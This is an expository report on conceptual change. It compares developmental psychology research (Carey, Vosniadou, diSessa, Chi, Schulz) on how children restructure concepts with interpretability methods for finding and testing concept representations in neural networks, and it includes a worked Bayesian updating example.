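# Conceptual change in minds and machines: how concepts are revised when evidence conflicts with them

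## What conceptual change is

Conceptual change is learning that alters the concepts a person thinks with and the relations among them. Most learning leaves these concepts unchanged. For example, a child who finds out that the shop shuts at six gains a belief that she can state in concepts she already had. Developmental psychologists, science educators and historians of science have studied conceptual change for decades, and researchers who look inside neural networks now have the tools to investigate whether anything like it happens there.

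Weight and density are a good first example. An adult comparing a large block of wood with a small block of steel can say that the wood weighs more and the steel is denser, but a six-year-old often cannot. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, gave a range of tasks to 78 children aged three to nine and concluded that those aged about five to seven had one concept where adults have two. Their concept of "heavy" included both heavy and heavy for its size, and they switched between the two without distinguishing them. By eight or nine, children had separate concepts of weight and density.

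Suppose a six-year-old thinks a steel block is heavier than a wooden one, and a balance shows that the wooden one is heavier. She can drop her belief and keep her concept of heaviness. This is belief revision, which means adding, dropping or reweighting beliefs without changing the concepts they are made of. Belief revision alone can't lead her to think that the wooden block is heavier but steel is denser, because that thought requires separate concepts of weight and density, which she doesn't yet have.

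Evidence can conflict with a concept as well as with a belief. In *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, Carey (2000) describes a puzzle for older elementary school children. The teacher asks them to imagine the weight of a pile of rice, then of one grain, then of half a grain, half of that, and so on. Most agree that at some point the rice weighs nothing. But a pile that weighs two grams can't be made up of pieces that weigh nothing. To resolve the contradiction, a student has to change what she means by weight, not just what she believes about rice. For young children, weight is basically how heavy a thing feels, so a speck of rice too light to feel seems to have no weight.

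### Concepts and the theories around them

On Carey's account, a concept is a unit of mental representation about the size of a single word, such as animal, alive, heat or weight. Beliefs consist of concepts. Carey points out in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* that a child must already have the concepts animal, dog and dalmatian to decide which of them the made-up word "blicket" means. A concept's core features are the ones that explain its other features, and two people can have the same features in mind but disagree about which are core.

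An intuitive theory is a connected set of concepts and causal laws that a learner uses to explain and predict what happens in a domain. Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, describes a mother who doubted that her four-year-old's concept of a baby differed from her own. She asked him whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said they do, and that dogs, cows and cats have babies too. When she asked about worms, he thought for a long time and answered that worms have short worms. He explained that babies are small, helpless versions of bigger creatures and need the bigger ones to look after them. A small worm is hardly more helpless than a large one, so it did not fit his concept of a baby.

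Carey allows that the story, taken alone, would also fit a boy who shares the adult's concepts and has one odd belief about worms. Other things preschoolers say about death, growth and the body lead her to think his concepts differ from the adult's. In their theory, an animal is above all a thing that acts, and reproduction is not yet part of what makes something an animal.

Concepts change in several ways. In differentiation, one concept splits into two, as when a learner comes to distinguish weight from density. A preschooler's "not alive" similarly covers both dead and inanimate things, which the child later learns to tell apart. In coalescence, two concepts merge into one. Preschoolers treat animals and plants as wholly different sorts of thing, and older children unite them under "living thing". A concept can also change its structure without splitting or merging, as when Newton turned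 weight from a property of one object into a relation between objects.

Such claims are hard to establish. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and his colleague Bärbel Inhelder found that some children thought popcorn grows heavier when it pops, because it gets bigger. Smith and colleagues point out that several states of mind would produce this answer. The child may have no concept of weight. She may have separate concepts of size and weight but wrongly believe that weight always increases with size. Or she may have a single concept that fuses the two, and only in that case would she need to differentiate them.

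Smith and colleagues tell these states apart by looking at how the child uses the concept in her theory. If the concept is fused, she should never apply one component systematically while leaving the other aside, and in some situations she should apply both haphazardly. She should also have no law that involves only one component and no belief about how the two are related. A child who believes that weight increases with size does have such a belief, so she must have two concepts. If a concept is missing altogether, no part of it should appear in any task. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence, and the diagnosis requires many tasks across the whole domain.

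### From the history of science to children

The idea of conceptual change comes from the study of scientific revolutions. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend both argued that successive theories can be incommensurable, meaning that claims made in the concepts of one cannot be fully stated in the concepts of the other. Feyerabend held that a theory determines the meaning of all its terms, including observation terms, so a change of theory changes them all. Kuhn later defended a narrower view, local incommensurability, in which a cluster of terms that people learn together and define by one another changes meaning while most of the language keeps its meaning.

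Phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off, is the usual example of conceptual change. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that what such a word refers to depends on the occasion. It refers to nothing when a chemist fixes its reference by the description "the principle given off during combustion", but when Joseph Priestley explains how to make "dephlogisticated air", he is talking about oxygen, or air rich in oxygen. This is how chemists on either side of the change could understand each other, and how historians can understand both.

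Kuhn argued that working out what a text's terms refer to is not enough to translate it. A modern reader can replace Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen" in one sentence and "oxygen-enriched air" in the next. Every sentence will then refer to something, but the text as a whole will no longer make sense. Priestley used one term because he thought all dephlogisticated substances shared an essential property, and the substitutions remove his reason for putting the sentences together. Kuhn concluded that historians have to learn Priestley's language and teach it to their readers.

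Drawing a new distinction does not always have this effect. A two-year-old who cannot tell collies from poodles will learn to, and she and the adults around her will go on using the concept dog. But the distinction between heat and temperature replaced an earlier concept. In earlier work with Marianne Wiser, Carey had found that the experimenters of the seventeenth-century Academy of Florence worked with a single "degree of heat", which sometimes meant what we call heat and sometimes what we call temperature. Joseph Black separated the two, and no theory since has used such a quantity. Combining two cups of water adds their heat but averages their temperatures, so pouring a cup at 80°F into a cup at 100°F gives water at 90°F.

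In 1929 Piaget reported that children under six or seven call the sun, bicycles and the wind alive. He also held that young children do not yet have true concepts, only diffuse wholes. Kuhn denied that the undifferentiated concepts of past science were inherently confused, since they functioned within their theories as well as any concept does. Carey applied this view to children, arguing that preschoolers and adults have different concepts of the same kind. In her account, the two systems are locally incommensurable when some concepts split (differentiation) and others merge (coalescence) together. Neither the child's undifferentiated concepts nor the adult's merged ones then have a role in the other's system.

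Critics of Carey's claim that children's and adults' languages are locally incommensurable can object that adults talk to four-year-olds without much trouble and that children learn their words from adults. Carey replies that local incommensurability leaves much common ground, and that children attach the words they hear to concepts they already have. She concedes that she knows of no childhood equivalent of "phlogiston", meaning a word in the child's language that an adult could not define. Newton's mechanics also has no word that could not be defined in Einstein's, yet Kuhn's followers count the two theories as incommensurable. Still, the concession means that her case rests on how whole sets of concepts fit together, which is harder to show than a single untranslatable word.

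Jerry Fodor argued that people can learn only those concepts that their existing concepts can already express. DiSessa and Sherin (1998), in *What changes in Conceptual Change*, agree that any account must distinguish conceptual change from the gradual accumulation of beliefs, but they start from Carey's way of drawing that distinction and react against it.

### What a concept could be in a neural network

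A neural network's weights are its stored parameters, which training changes. Its activations are the temporary values it computes for one input. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It processes text in layers. At every layer, each token has a list of activations, and the components of the next layer add their results to that list. Mathematically, the list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

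*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. This definition is less demanding than Carey's because it requires no surrounding theory or core features. A network could gain thousands of concepts in this sense without any conceptual change, which is why the relations among them matter so much.

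The simplest proposal for where a network represents a concept is the linear representation hypothesis, in which a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If φ is that direction and h(x) is the activations for an input x, the product φ·h(x) measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to the activations pushes the output towards the concept. In the strong version, every concept is best represented this way, and h(x) is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list many counterexamples.

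A model's representations of related concepts can also form a shape. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its activations for each answer. The seven averages lie in calendar order around a loop. When the researchers moved the activations along the loop, the answer passed through the days in order, but when they moved them in a straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days.

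Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found seven separate states along the loop of a model's weekday activations, with no sign of meaning in the gaps between them. Moving a weekday's activations along the loop towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour at which the model expected a train to leave. An equally large push in a different direction that tracks early and late shifted the expected time by one to two hours. The days do follow calendar order, but the continuous ring seems to be an artefact of drawing a curve through seven points.

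Another problem with single vectors is that they move when the context changes, so a shift in one is weak evidence of conceptual change. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied 23 models from six families and found that a change of context moves different concepts in different directions and by different amounts. The concepts' positions relative to one another were much more consistent from model to model. In a network, differentiation should look like one direction or cluster splitting into two that the network can vary separately. Coalescence should look like two clusters moving closer together and coming to have the same effects on the output.

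### Reading a concept and showing that the network uses it

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as the truth of a sentence, from a network's activations. If it does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. That doesn't show that the network uses the information, and Barez and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. The information may be left over from an earlier step without being used in any later one. The probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property, as word frequency accompanies part of speech. A powerful enough probe may even compute the property itself. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its score on them from its score on the real task. This detects a probe that computes too much itself, but it doesn't show whether the network uses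 the information.

Activation patching addresses use directly. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the activations from one run into the same place in the other, and lets the computation finish. If the output shifts towards that of the input the activations came from, those activations help to cause it. (Erasing the information is another test, though a network that carries on as before may simply hold a second copy.)

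Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied probing and activation patching to an image network they had trained to count squares and rectangles. The network cuts each image into patches and computes activations for every patch. In its final layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing an object with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers the probe did much worse, but copying an object's activations from a two-object image onto the same object in a one-object image changed the answer from one to two. So a probe can either overstate or understate how much the network uses a piece of information. An inert representation is information that a probe can read but that the network does not use for the task at hand.

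The same gap between recovering information from a model and controlling its predictions appears for relations among concepts, where it matters most for this report. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear method recovers a word's parent category from the activations of four language models, with accuracy between about 0.5 and 0.9. Intervening along the same directions controlled the models' word predictions to very different degrees. In Qwen3 14B, the method often recovered the category reasonably well, but the intervention had little effect.

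A network can revise its concepts in two ways. The first is training, which changes the network's weights. This includes both the original training and fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) finds that, during such training, semantically similar concepts interfere with one another more strongly than weakly related ones. The second way is in-context learning, in which a language model adapts to information in its prompt (the text that a user supplies), such as a new meaning for a familiar word. This changes the model's activations but not its weights.

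### Four questions to ask of any case

One test of conceptual change is whether the relations among concepts have changed, or only single beliefs. A child who learns that this steel block outweighs that wooden one has changed a belief, but if she begins to explain an object's weight by its size and material, several of her concepts have changed together. Carey holds that weight, density, volume and matter define one another and that children acquire them as a set. Applying this test to a neural network means comparing the relations among many concepts before and after learning, because the network can correct one answer without changing those relations.

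One test of conceptual change is whether it reaches cases that nobody taught. The boy's answers about pigeons, dogs, cows and cats all sounded like an adult's, and only his answer about a worm showed that his concept was different. Likewise, a network that gives a new fact on request may have learned little more than the sentence. To find out, researchers need to ask it about things that follow from the fact but did not appear in the training data or the prompt.

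To tell whether a child uses a new conceptual structure, psychologists have to rely on what the child explains and predicts. With a neural network, researchers can intervene on the activations and observe the output. They need to intervene because models can encode new meanings from a prompt and still struggle to use them, as *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports.

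Conceptual changes differ in how long they last. In a language model, a rearrangement of concepts that exists only in activations ends with the prompt that produced it, however thorough it was, while a change to the weights persists until further training undoes it. The old concept need not disappear for a change to last. A historian who has learned to read Priestley in his own terms can still think in terms of phlogiston when she wants to, while continuing to explain fires with oxygen.

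## Evidence that children's concepts are restructured

If a child's concept differs from an adult's, and she isn't just missing a fact, she should make mistakes on many questions that look unrelated to an adult, and she should stop making all of them at about the same age. Psychologists have reported this pattern in children's ideas about living things, matter and the earth, though the evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

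### Alive, dead and inanimate

Carey found that when preschoolers are asked for examples of things that are not alive, they name George Washington, their grandfather, monsters, fairies and pictures, but not tables and chairs. The same children say that the sun is alive. Carey argues that they can't be judging whether it is animate, because they have no concept of the inanimate separate from the dead. She thinks they are deciding whether it is active, real and present, or dead, imaginary or only a picture.

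At about three and a half, Carey's daughter Eliza said that her toy bear was dead, and then asked how that could be. The bear had never been alive, so she decided it was in between alive and dead. A couple of months later she thought it was funny that you can see statues, which aren't alive, when you couldn't see her dead grandfather. Carey explained that things like chairs are never alive and so can't die. Eliza agreed, but found it just as funny that she could see tables and chairs. A child who had the adult's separate concepts of dead and never alive, and merely lacked some information, would have no reason to find any of this odd.

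One child's remarks are weak evidence, but a 1940 experiment by Russell and Dennis supports the same conclusion. They told children that a cat is alive, but that if it gets run over it is dead. Then they asked whether a car, the sun and a tree were alive or dead. The question about the car makes no sense to an adult, because only something that can live can be dead. The children's answers were indistinguishable from those of children asked to choose between "alive" and "not alive".

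Preschoolers' ideas about the body fit this account. They know of little inside it except blood and bones, and they give each organ a single job, so that the stomach is for food and the brain is for thinking. They class eating with playing and having a bath, as something a whole person does, and they don't realise that all animals eat, breathe and have babies. By about ten, children think of the body as a set of containers, with lungs for air and a stomach for food, and they know that blood carries both to every part. At that age they also begin to explain death as a breakdown of the body. One child told the psychologist Gerald Koocher, "When the heart stops, blood stops circulating, you stop breathing, and that's it."

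Carey and Spelke (1996), in *Science and Core Knowledge*, list other concepts that change over the same years. The child's concept of family splits into a biological and a social one. Children come to judge an animal's species more by its origins than its looks. They stop treating people as the model for all behaving things and see them as one kind of animal among many. They also come to group plants with animals as living things, whereas preschoolers think it is nonsense to say that a plant eats or has babies. It is hard to think of a single fact children could learn at school that would change all of these judgments.

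Researchers disagree about where the change starts. Carey thinks that preschoolers understand animals through psychology, in terms of what the animals want and do. Others credit preschoolers with a biology of their own, based on hidden essences or on what body parts are for. If the others are right, children have less restructuring to do than Carey first thought. Carey also reports later work suggesting that children acquire the new biology at seven or eight instead of ten. She points out that on either view preschoolers know many facts about animals that they haven't yet fitted into any causal account.

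### Weight, matter and repeated halving

According to Carey's *Cognitive Science and Science Education*, young children believe that sugar stops existing when it dissolves in water, that a small piece of styrofoam weighs nothing, and that shadows are made of some kind of stuff, just as tables are. All three beliefs follow if a child counts as stuff whatever she can see and judges weight by feel. Telling her that sugar water still contains sugar would correct one of the beliefs but leave her reasons for the others in place.

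Asking about very small pieces is a good way to find out which concept a child has, because children can't rely on their senses to answer. Smith, Solomon and Carey (2005), in *Never Getting to Zero*, interviewed children in the third to sixth grades, roughly eight to twelve years old, about dividing physical quantities and numbers. Children who mentioned without prompting that there are numbers between 0 and 1 were much more likely to say that repeatedly halving a number never gets to zero. These children were also better at judging which of two fractions or decimals is larger, tended to understand a fraction as one number divided by another, and were much more likely to think that physical quantities can be halved forever.

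The connection between number and matter is interesting because a child who has not been taught fractions should do badly on fractions, but her lack of teaching doesn't explain why she would think that a speck of matter has no weight. Smith, Solomon and Carey concluded that children use what they know of each domain to rethink the other. However, a correlation between tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because older, brighter or better-taught children may do well on all of the questions whether or not one concept depends on another.

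TERC, an American organisation for education research, found some evidence of a more specific connection in its own work with schoolchildren. Only a few of them saw that repeated halving of a number goes on for ever, but some of those few talked about "cutting" the number and remarked on how similar the two problems were. (The analogy eventually fails, since one can't go on halving matter for ever.)

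TERC's third graders had compared how heavy an object felt with the reading of a balance, marked weights along a line, and considered what happens to the weight of a four-gram piece of clay as they halve it repeatedly. TERC reports that most still found it easier to accept that invisibly small pieces exist than that they take up space and weigh something. So children don't acquire all the judgments that make up the adult concept of matter at the same time. Carey's account can allow for this, since a restructuring that takes years must have intermediate stages, but "changing together" in that account can't mean changing all at once.

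### The shape of the earth

Many children say that the earth is round and also that it has an edge from which people could fall. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, argued that these answers are consistent with each other because the children are describing a different earth from the one in the textbook.

The study involved 60 children from an elementary school in Urbana, Illinois, with 20 each from the first, third and fifth grades and average ages of about seven, ten and eleven. Each child answered 48 questions on astronomy, 15 of them about the shape of the earth. For each shape a child might imagine, the researchers worked out the answers she would give if she consistently imagined the earth that way, then looked for the shape that fitted her actual answers.

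On this scoring, 23 of the children thought of the earth as a sphere. Another 12 thought of it as a hollow sphere, with people living on flat ground deep inside. Eight believed in two earths, a flat one that people live on and a round one in the sky, and four described a sphere flattened at the top and bottom, where people live. Only two thought the earth was flat, one describing a disc and the other a rectangle. The remaining 11 gave answers that didn't clearly fit any model. Vosniadou and Brewer explain the hollow and double earths as compromises. In their account, children start out assuming that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall, and when adults tell them that the earth is a ball, they look for a shape that fits both their assumptions and what they have been told.

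If a child who thinks the earth is flat lacked only the fact that it's a sphere, her beliefs about the sky need not be affected. In *Constraints on Knowledge Acquisition*, Vosniadou and Brewer (1993) checked this by comparing children's ideas of the earth's shape with their explanations of night. Ten children believed in a flat earth or in two earths, and eight of them had an identifiable explanation of night. All eight said that the sun went behind something, went down to the ground or moved off into space, and none said that the earth turns. Of the 39 children who thought the earth was some kind of sphere, 21 explained night by a turning earth. One would expect this connection if a child's idea of the earth limits what else she can think, since it is hard to imagine the ground spinning.

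There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Of the 14 children who described the sun and moon as going up and down or out into space, 13 were first graders. Younger children may just know less about both the earth and the night, which would make the two beliefs correlate even if neither constrained the other. The researchers also drew up their list of possible explanations partly from the answers they were going to classify, and even then only 38 of the 60 children fitted a coherent model of day and night.

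### How the questions affect the answers

Gavin Nobes, Georgia Panagiotaki and their colleagues think that most of these strange earths result from the way children are tested. In an account of their work, *What on Earth…?*, Jarrett (2005) notes that a child asked to draw the earth may draw it flat because that is easier. The word "earth" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the planet or the ground. The anthropologist Tim Ingold re-examines a 1992 interview with a girl called Darcy, who said that the earth is round but admitted that it isn't when the interviewer used "earth" to mean the ground. Vosniadou and Brewer would say that Darcy believes in two earths. Ingold thinks she was consistent and had merely noticed that the interviewer had changed what the word meant.

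Questioning children in other ways gives quite different results. In *Is the world round or flat?*, 59 children aged six to eight and 33 adults chose among ready-made answers and three-dimensional models of the earth, and even the youngest children preferred the scientific ones. In *Heavenly Talk*, Schoultz, Säljö and Wyndhamn (2001) interviewed children with a globe in front of them, and the difficulties reported in earlier studies largely disappeared. Drawings and open questions, which Vosniadou and Brewer used, increase the number of children who seem to have a naive model.

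Researchers have also given the test to people who know the right answer. Nobes and Panagiotaki (2009), in *Mental models or methodological artefacts?*, gave 484 adults either the original task or a version with clearer wording. Many of those who took the original produced the same drawings and answers that had led researchers to credit children with naive models of the earth. Such responses were far less common with the clearer wording. Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022) then gave the children's test to expert astronomers, and many of them gave answers that would count as naive. Astronomers know the shape of the earth, so the test must sometimes classify people wrongly.

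Vosniadou and her colleagues reply that a child can recognise the right answer in a list, or on a globe, without being able to reason with it. There is some support for this, since combining models with ready-made answers produces more scientific answers than drawings and open questions do, but also more children whose answers don't fit together. One would expect this pattern if children had learned that the earth is a ball but not yet worked out what follows from it, and equally if they had never had a coherent model. The earth studies are therefore good evidence that children learn the earth's shape before they can use it to explain things, but poor evidence that they really hold a theory of a hollow earth. A case for conceptual change has to rest mainly on studies of how children understand living things and matter.

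### Whether new beliefs would be enough

Even if the children's answers are genuine, they may not show that children have different concepts. In *Incommensurability in cognitive guise*, Khalidi (1998) finds a more modest reading for most of Carey's examples. He thinks the boy in the worm story shares his mother's concept of a baby and has one odd belief, a reading Carey rejected. The child who calls the sun alive may mean what adults mean by "active". Only the child's "dead" matches no adult concept, so Khalidi accepts that we would need to invent a word for it. But he says two systems are incommensurable only if a whole cluster of connected terms resists translation, so one invented word is not enough.

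Carey would answer that "dead" is connected to "alive", "animal" and "baby", so they all change together. Khalidi thinks this doesn't follow, because people often give up beliefs they once treated as definitions and go on using the same concept. The words around "dead" can keep their meanings even if "dead" gets a new one.

He also argues that if the boy's concept of a baby only partly overlaps with his mother's, the two don't really disagree about whether worms have babies, though they plainly seem to. He adds that if children replaced most of their concepts at once, it would be a mystery how they got from the old set to the new one. Learning is much easier to understand if most concepts stay the same while the child adds and drops beliefs.

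Carey and Spelke answer the mystery by arguing that the concepts that stay the same give the child a framework for learning the new ones. The argument about disagreement is harder to assess because it depends on what a concept is. Khalidi takes concepts to be tools for interpreting people. An adult either uses her own word to report a child's thought or does not, so on his view two people either share a concept or they don't. Carey takes concepts to be mental representations, and Khalidi grants that partial overlap is natural on such a view.

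Khalidi's translation of "alive" as "active" is weaker, because it fits what children say about the sun but not about fairies and monsters. Fairies and monsters are active in stories, yet preschoolers give them as examples of things that aren't alive. If "alive" also needs an invented word, the cluster of words that are hard to translate gets larger. Still, his reading of "baby" seems perfectly possible.

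### Theories, loose pieces and wrong categories

Andrea diSessa, an education researcher who began in physics, doubts that beginners have a theory. He thinks that untaught knowledge of the physical world consists of many small pieces that people pick up from everyday events, such as the idea that more effort gets a bigger result or that motion dies away by itself. Each situation brings some of these pieces to mind. In his view, people learn physics by finding out which pieces to trust in which situations and how they fit together, rather than by replacing an old theory.

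The best case for this view comes from older students' ideas about force. In a well-known problem, students mark the forces on a tossed coin. Ignoring the air, the only force on the rising coin is gravity, but even after a year of college physics, people often add an upward arrow for the force of the throw. The psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that they hold a version of the medieval impetus theory, in which a moving object carries a supply of force that gradually runs out.

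According to Carey, the physics educator Laurence Viennot found that students mean two things by "force". Sometimes they mean a push or pull on an object, and at other times, especially when a problem draws attention to the object's motion, they mean something inside the object that keeps it going. Carey interprets this as a single undifferentiated concept, like the young child's concept of weight. But students would give the same answers if they had two separate pieces of knowledge that came to mind in different problems.

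Researchers can test these readings by changing details of a problem that should not matter to someone with a theory. Christos Ioannides and Vosniadou reported that most of the Greek children they tested consistently used one of a few meanings of "force". DiSessa, Gillespie and Esterly followed their procedure closely with American students but did not find the same consistency (*Coherence Versus Fragmentation in the Development of the Concept of Force*, 2004). When they added new situations, students changed their answers systematically in response to features that the Greek study had not considered, so the evidence on force favours diSessa's reading.

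Carey replies to the charge that students have only unconnected tricks rather than a theory by arguing that a theory has to be consistent only about the things it was made to explain. Followers of any historical theory could also be confused by questions about cases at its edges. This is reasonable, but unless researchers say in advance which questions are central, they can dismiss any inconsistent answer as an edge case. The research on living things is less open to this objection than the research on force, because preschoolers are confused about death, bodies and babies, which are clearly central to biology, and the confusions have a common source.

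Michelene Chi, a cognitive psychologist, has a different explanation of why some ideas are so hard to learn. In her early work with Robert Glaser and Ernest Rees, she described how beginners group physics problems by the objects in them, such as pulleys, while experts group them by the law needed to solve them. Carey calls this weak restructuring, because the expert relates concepts in new ways but shares most of those concepts with the beginner. In Chi's later account, the hardest misconceptions come from putting something in the wrong basic category. Students think of heat, light and electric current as substances, when they are processes. As long as students make this mistake about current, they interpret every new fact about it as a fact about an imaginary fluid.

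If Chi is right, teaching the category before the topic should help. In *Helping Students Understand Challenging Topics in Science Through Ontology Training*, Slotta and Chi (2006) taught one group of students about processes of the relevant kind, without mentioning electricity, and gave a control group an unrelated task. Both groups then studied the same text on electric current. The students who had learned the category gave better explanations and solved more of the problems. DiSessa's view gives no obvious reason to expect this result, which is good evidence that wrong categories hold some learners back.

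Chi's account also fits children's concept of the earth, which they at first treat as a piece of ground and later put with the planets. It fits weight and density less well. Both are properties of matter, and the child has one concept where she needs two, so moving that concept to another category would not help. And if, as Carey claims, preschoolers don't yet have the category of living things, they can't move plants into it.

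Khalidi and Carey also make different predictions. If children develop mainly by adding beliefs to concepts that stay the same, then someone who knows what an older child knows about animals should think about them much as an older child does. Carey and Spelke describe a study of ten adolescents and adults with Williams syndrome, a rare condition that impairs analytic thinking but spares much of language. The participants knew as much about animals as young adolescents typically do, including which bodily features go with having a backbone. Yet none of them had an older child's understanding of biology, and they still organised what they knew around a preschooler's concepts of life.

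Ten people with an unusual condition are a small sample, and their difficulty with analysis may have made the questions harder for them. Khalidi could also say that they lacked the relevant beliefs about how the body keeps itself going. But telling children such things doesn't always work. Carl Johnson and Henry Wellman asked fifth graders what the brain is for, and many said we need it for thinking and remembering but not for breathing or sneezing. One class had just spent two weeks studying the brain, including the part of the nervous system that controls breathing. Its pupils were as likely as children who hadn't had the lessons to say that breathing doesn't need a brain.

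## How children weigh evidence against what they already believe

A person with good grounds for a belief shouldn't give it up at the first contrary sign, so the fifth graders whose lessons made no difference weren't necessarily being stubborn. Schulz, Bonawitz and Griffiths (2007), in *Can Being Scared Cause Tummy Aches?*, give the example of seeing a vase float in mid-air. That should be enough to overturn your belief that no magic show is on, but not your belief that unsupported objects fall.

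### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much an observation should change one's beliefs. Suppose a learner is choosing among several hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. The prior, P(h), is how strongly she believes hypothesis h before she makes an observation d. The likelihood, P(d|h), is how probable that observation would be if h were true. Her belief in h afterwards is the posterior:

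P(h|d) = P(d|h) × P(h) ÷ [the sum of P(d|h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′]

So she multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to 1. In *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues describe this as sharing out a fixed amount of belief, so whatever one hypothesis gains, the others lose.

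Suppose a seven-year-old gives a probability of 0.95 to her theory that every block balances at its middle, and 0.05 to a rival theory that blocks balance nearer their heavy end. She then sees three lopsided blocks balance off-centre. She may have misjudged where the middle is, so assume that each observation has a probability of 0.8 under the rival theory and 0.2 under her own. After the first block, the rival's score is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 and the old theory's is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. Dividing 0.04 by the total, 0.23, gives the rival a probability of about 0.17. The second block raises it to 0.46 and the third to 0.77, so she should now change her mind.

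Now suppose she considers a third possibility, that blocks balance at their middle unless something hidden, such as a magnet, holds them up. This is her old theory plus an exception. Suppose also that it fits what she saw exactly as well as the rival does, and that she starts by giving the old theory a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each.

| Blocks seen | Old theory (of two) | Rival (of two) | Old theory (of three) | Old theory plus exception | Rival (of three) |
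|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The exception and the rival each end with a probability of 0.44. Under both the old theory and the exception, blocks normally balance at their middle, and the two have a combined probability of 0.56. The same three blocks would have overturned her theory if the rival had been the only alternative, but now they leave most of it intact. More blocks of the same kind won't separate the exception from the rival, because each one supports both equally. She needs a case where the two predict different results, such as a lopsided block that balances off-centre after she has checked it for magnets.

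A vague exception such as "blocks sometimes stick in odd places" loses to a theory that correctly predicts the place, because a hypothesis that allows many outcomes has to spread its probability over all of them. Perfors and colleagues imagine a child learning the made-up word "fep". If someone points to one Dalmatian and says "fep", the word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. But if the word meant any kind of dog, it would be an odd coincidence for the first three examples all to be Dalmatians. If a hypothesis allows ten equally likely outcomes where its rival allows one, each observation is a tenth as probable under it, and three observations together are a thousandth as probable.

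Bayes' rule distributes belief among hypotheses the learner already has, but it doesn't explain how learners come up with new ones. For example, a six-year-old with a single concept covering both weight and density can't assign any probability to a hypothesis that distinguishes the two.

### Whether being scared can cause a tummy ache

Preschoolers consider how likely something was beforehand when they weigh new evidence. *Reconstructing constructivism* reviews experiments with a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. Children saw one block set off the machine alone, then saw the same block and a second one set it off together. They were less inclined to call the second block a blicket if they had heard that blickets were rare. In another experiment, children assumed that a block had to touch the machine to set it off, but dropped the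 assumption when the machine responded best to objects waved above it.

Schulz and colleagues wanted to set ambiguous evidence against a belief that preschoolers hold firmly, so they chose the belief that feelings don't cause bodily symptoms. Preschoolers typically deny, for example, that frustration can give you a headache.

The experiment used two picture books with 80 children aged three to five. In one, Bunny is nervous about show-and-tell. Every morning for a week she feels scared, eats something different and gets a tummy ache. In the afternoons she eats other things and feels fine. In the other book, Bambi runs through cattails and one other kind of place each morning and gets itchy spots. The pattern of evidence is the same, but the recurring cause is a feeling in Bunny's story and a plant in Bambi's. Forty-eight children heard both whole stories, and the other 32 heard only Sunday's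 page of each. The experimenter then asked whether Bunny's tummy ache came from feeling scared or from eating a sandwich, with a matching question about Bambi.

Among the four- and five-year-olds, 12% blamed fear after hearing only Sunday's page and 50% after hearing the whole week. All of those who heard Bambi's whole week blamed the cattails. Children of about three and a half learned just as well from Bambi's story (94% chose the cattails), but only 12% blamed fear, no more than without the evidence. The youngest children learned from neither story. Schulz and colleagues can't say whether the three-and-a-half-year-olds had a stronger prior belief, found ambiguous evidence harder to follow when it conflicted with that belief, or were worse at updating their beliefs.

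They compared the oldest group's answers with a Bayesian model in which each food has a 0.4 chance of being a cause of tummy aches and fear has a 0.1 chance. If fear isn't a cause, seven aches are practically impossible unless all seven foods are causes, which has a probability of 0.4 to the seventh power, or about 0.0016. By Sunday, the probability that fear is a cause is therefore over 98% in the model. The sandwich may also be a cause, in which case the model divides its choices equally between the two. Overall, it chooses fear about 79% of the time, compared with 17% given Sunday's page alone.

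Schulz and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between the model's predictions and the choices of the four- and five-year-olds. But with these settings, the model picks the cattails about 80% of the time, so by the end of the week its predictions for the two stories are almost the same, while the children responded to the stories very differently. Their choices shifted in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but in Bunny's story they shifted less than the model's. The children may have had a further hypothesis that fits every page, such as that Bunny can't eat in the mornings.

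Since half the children chose fear from two options, they might have been confused and guessing. Schulz and colleagues checked this with 40 more children, half of whom heard a version of Bunny's story with three possible causes each morning. Of these, 55% chose fear, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. All 40 then heard about a puppy who was worried about starting school and had a sore stomach, and had to explain why its stomach hurt. Of those who had heard Bunny's story, 70% gave a psychological explanation, as did 30% of the others.

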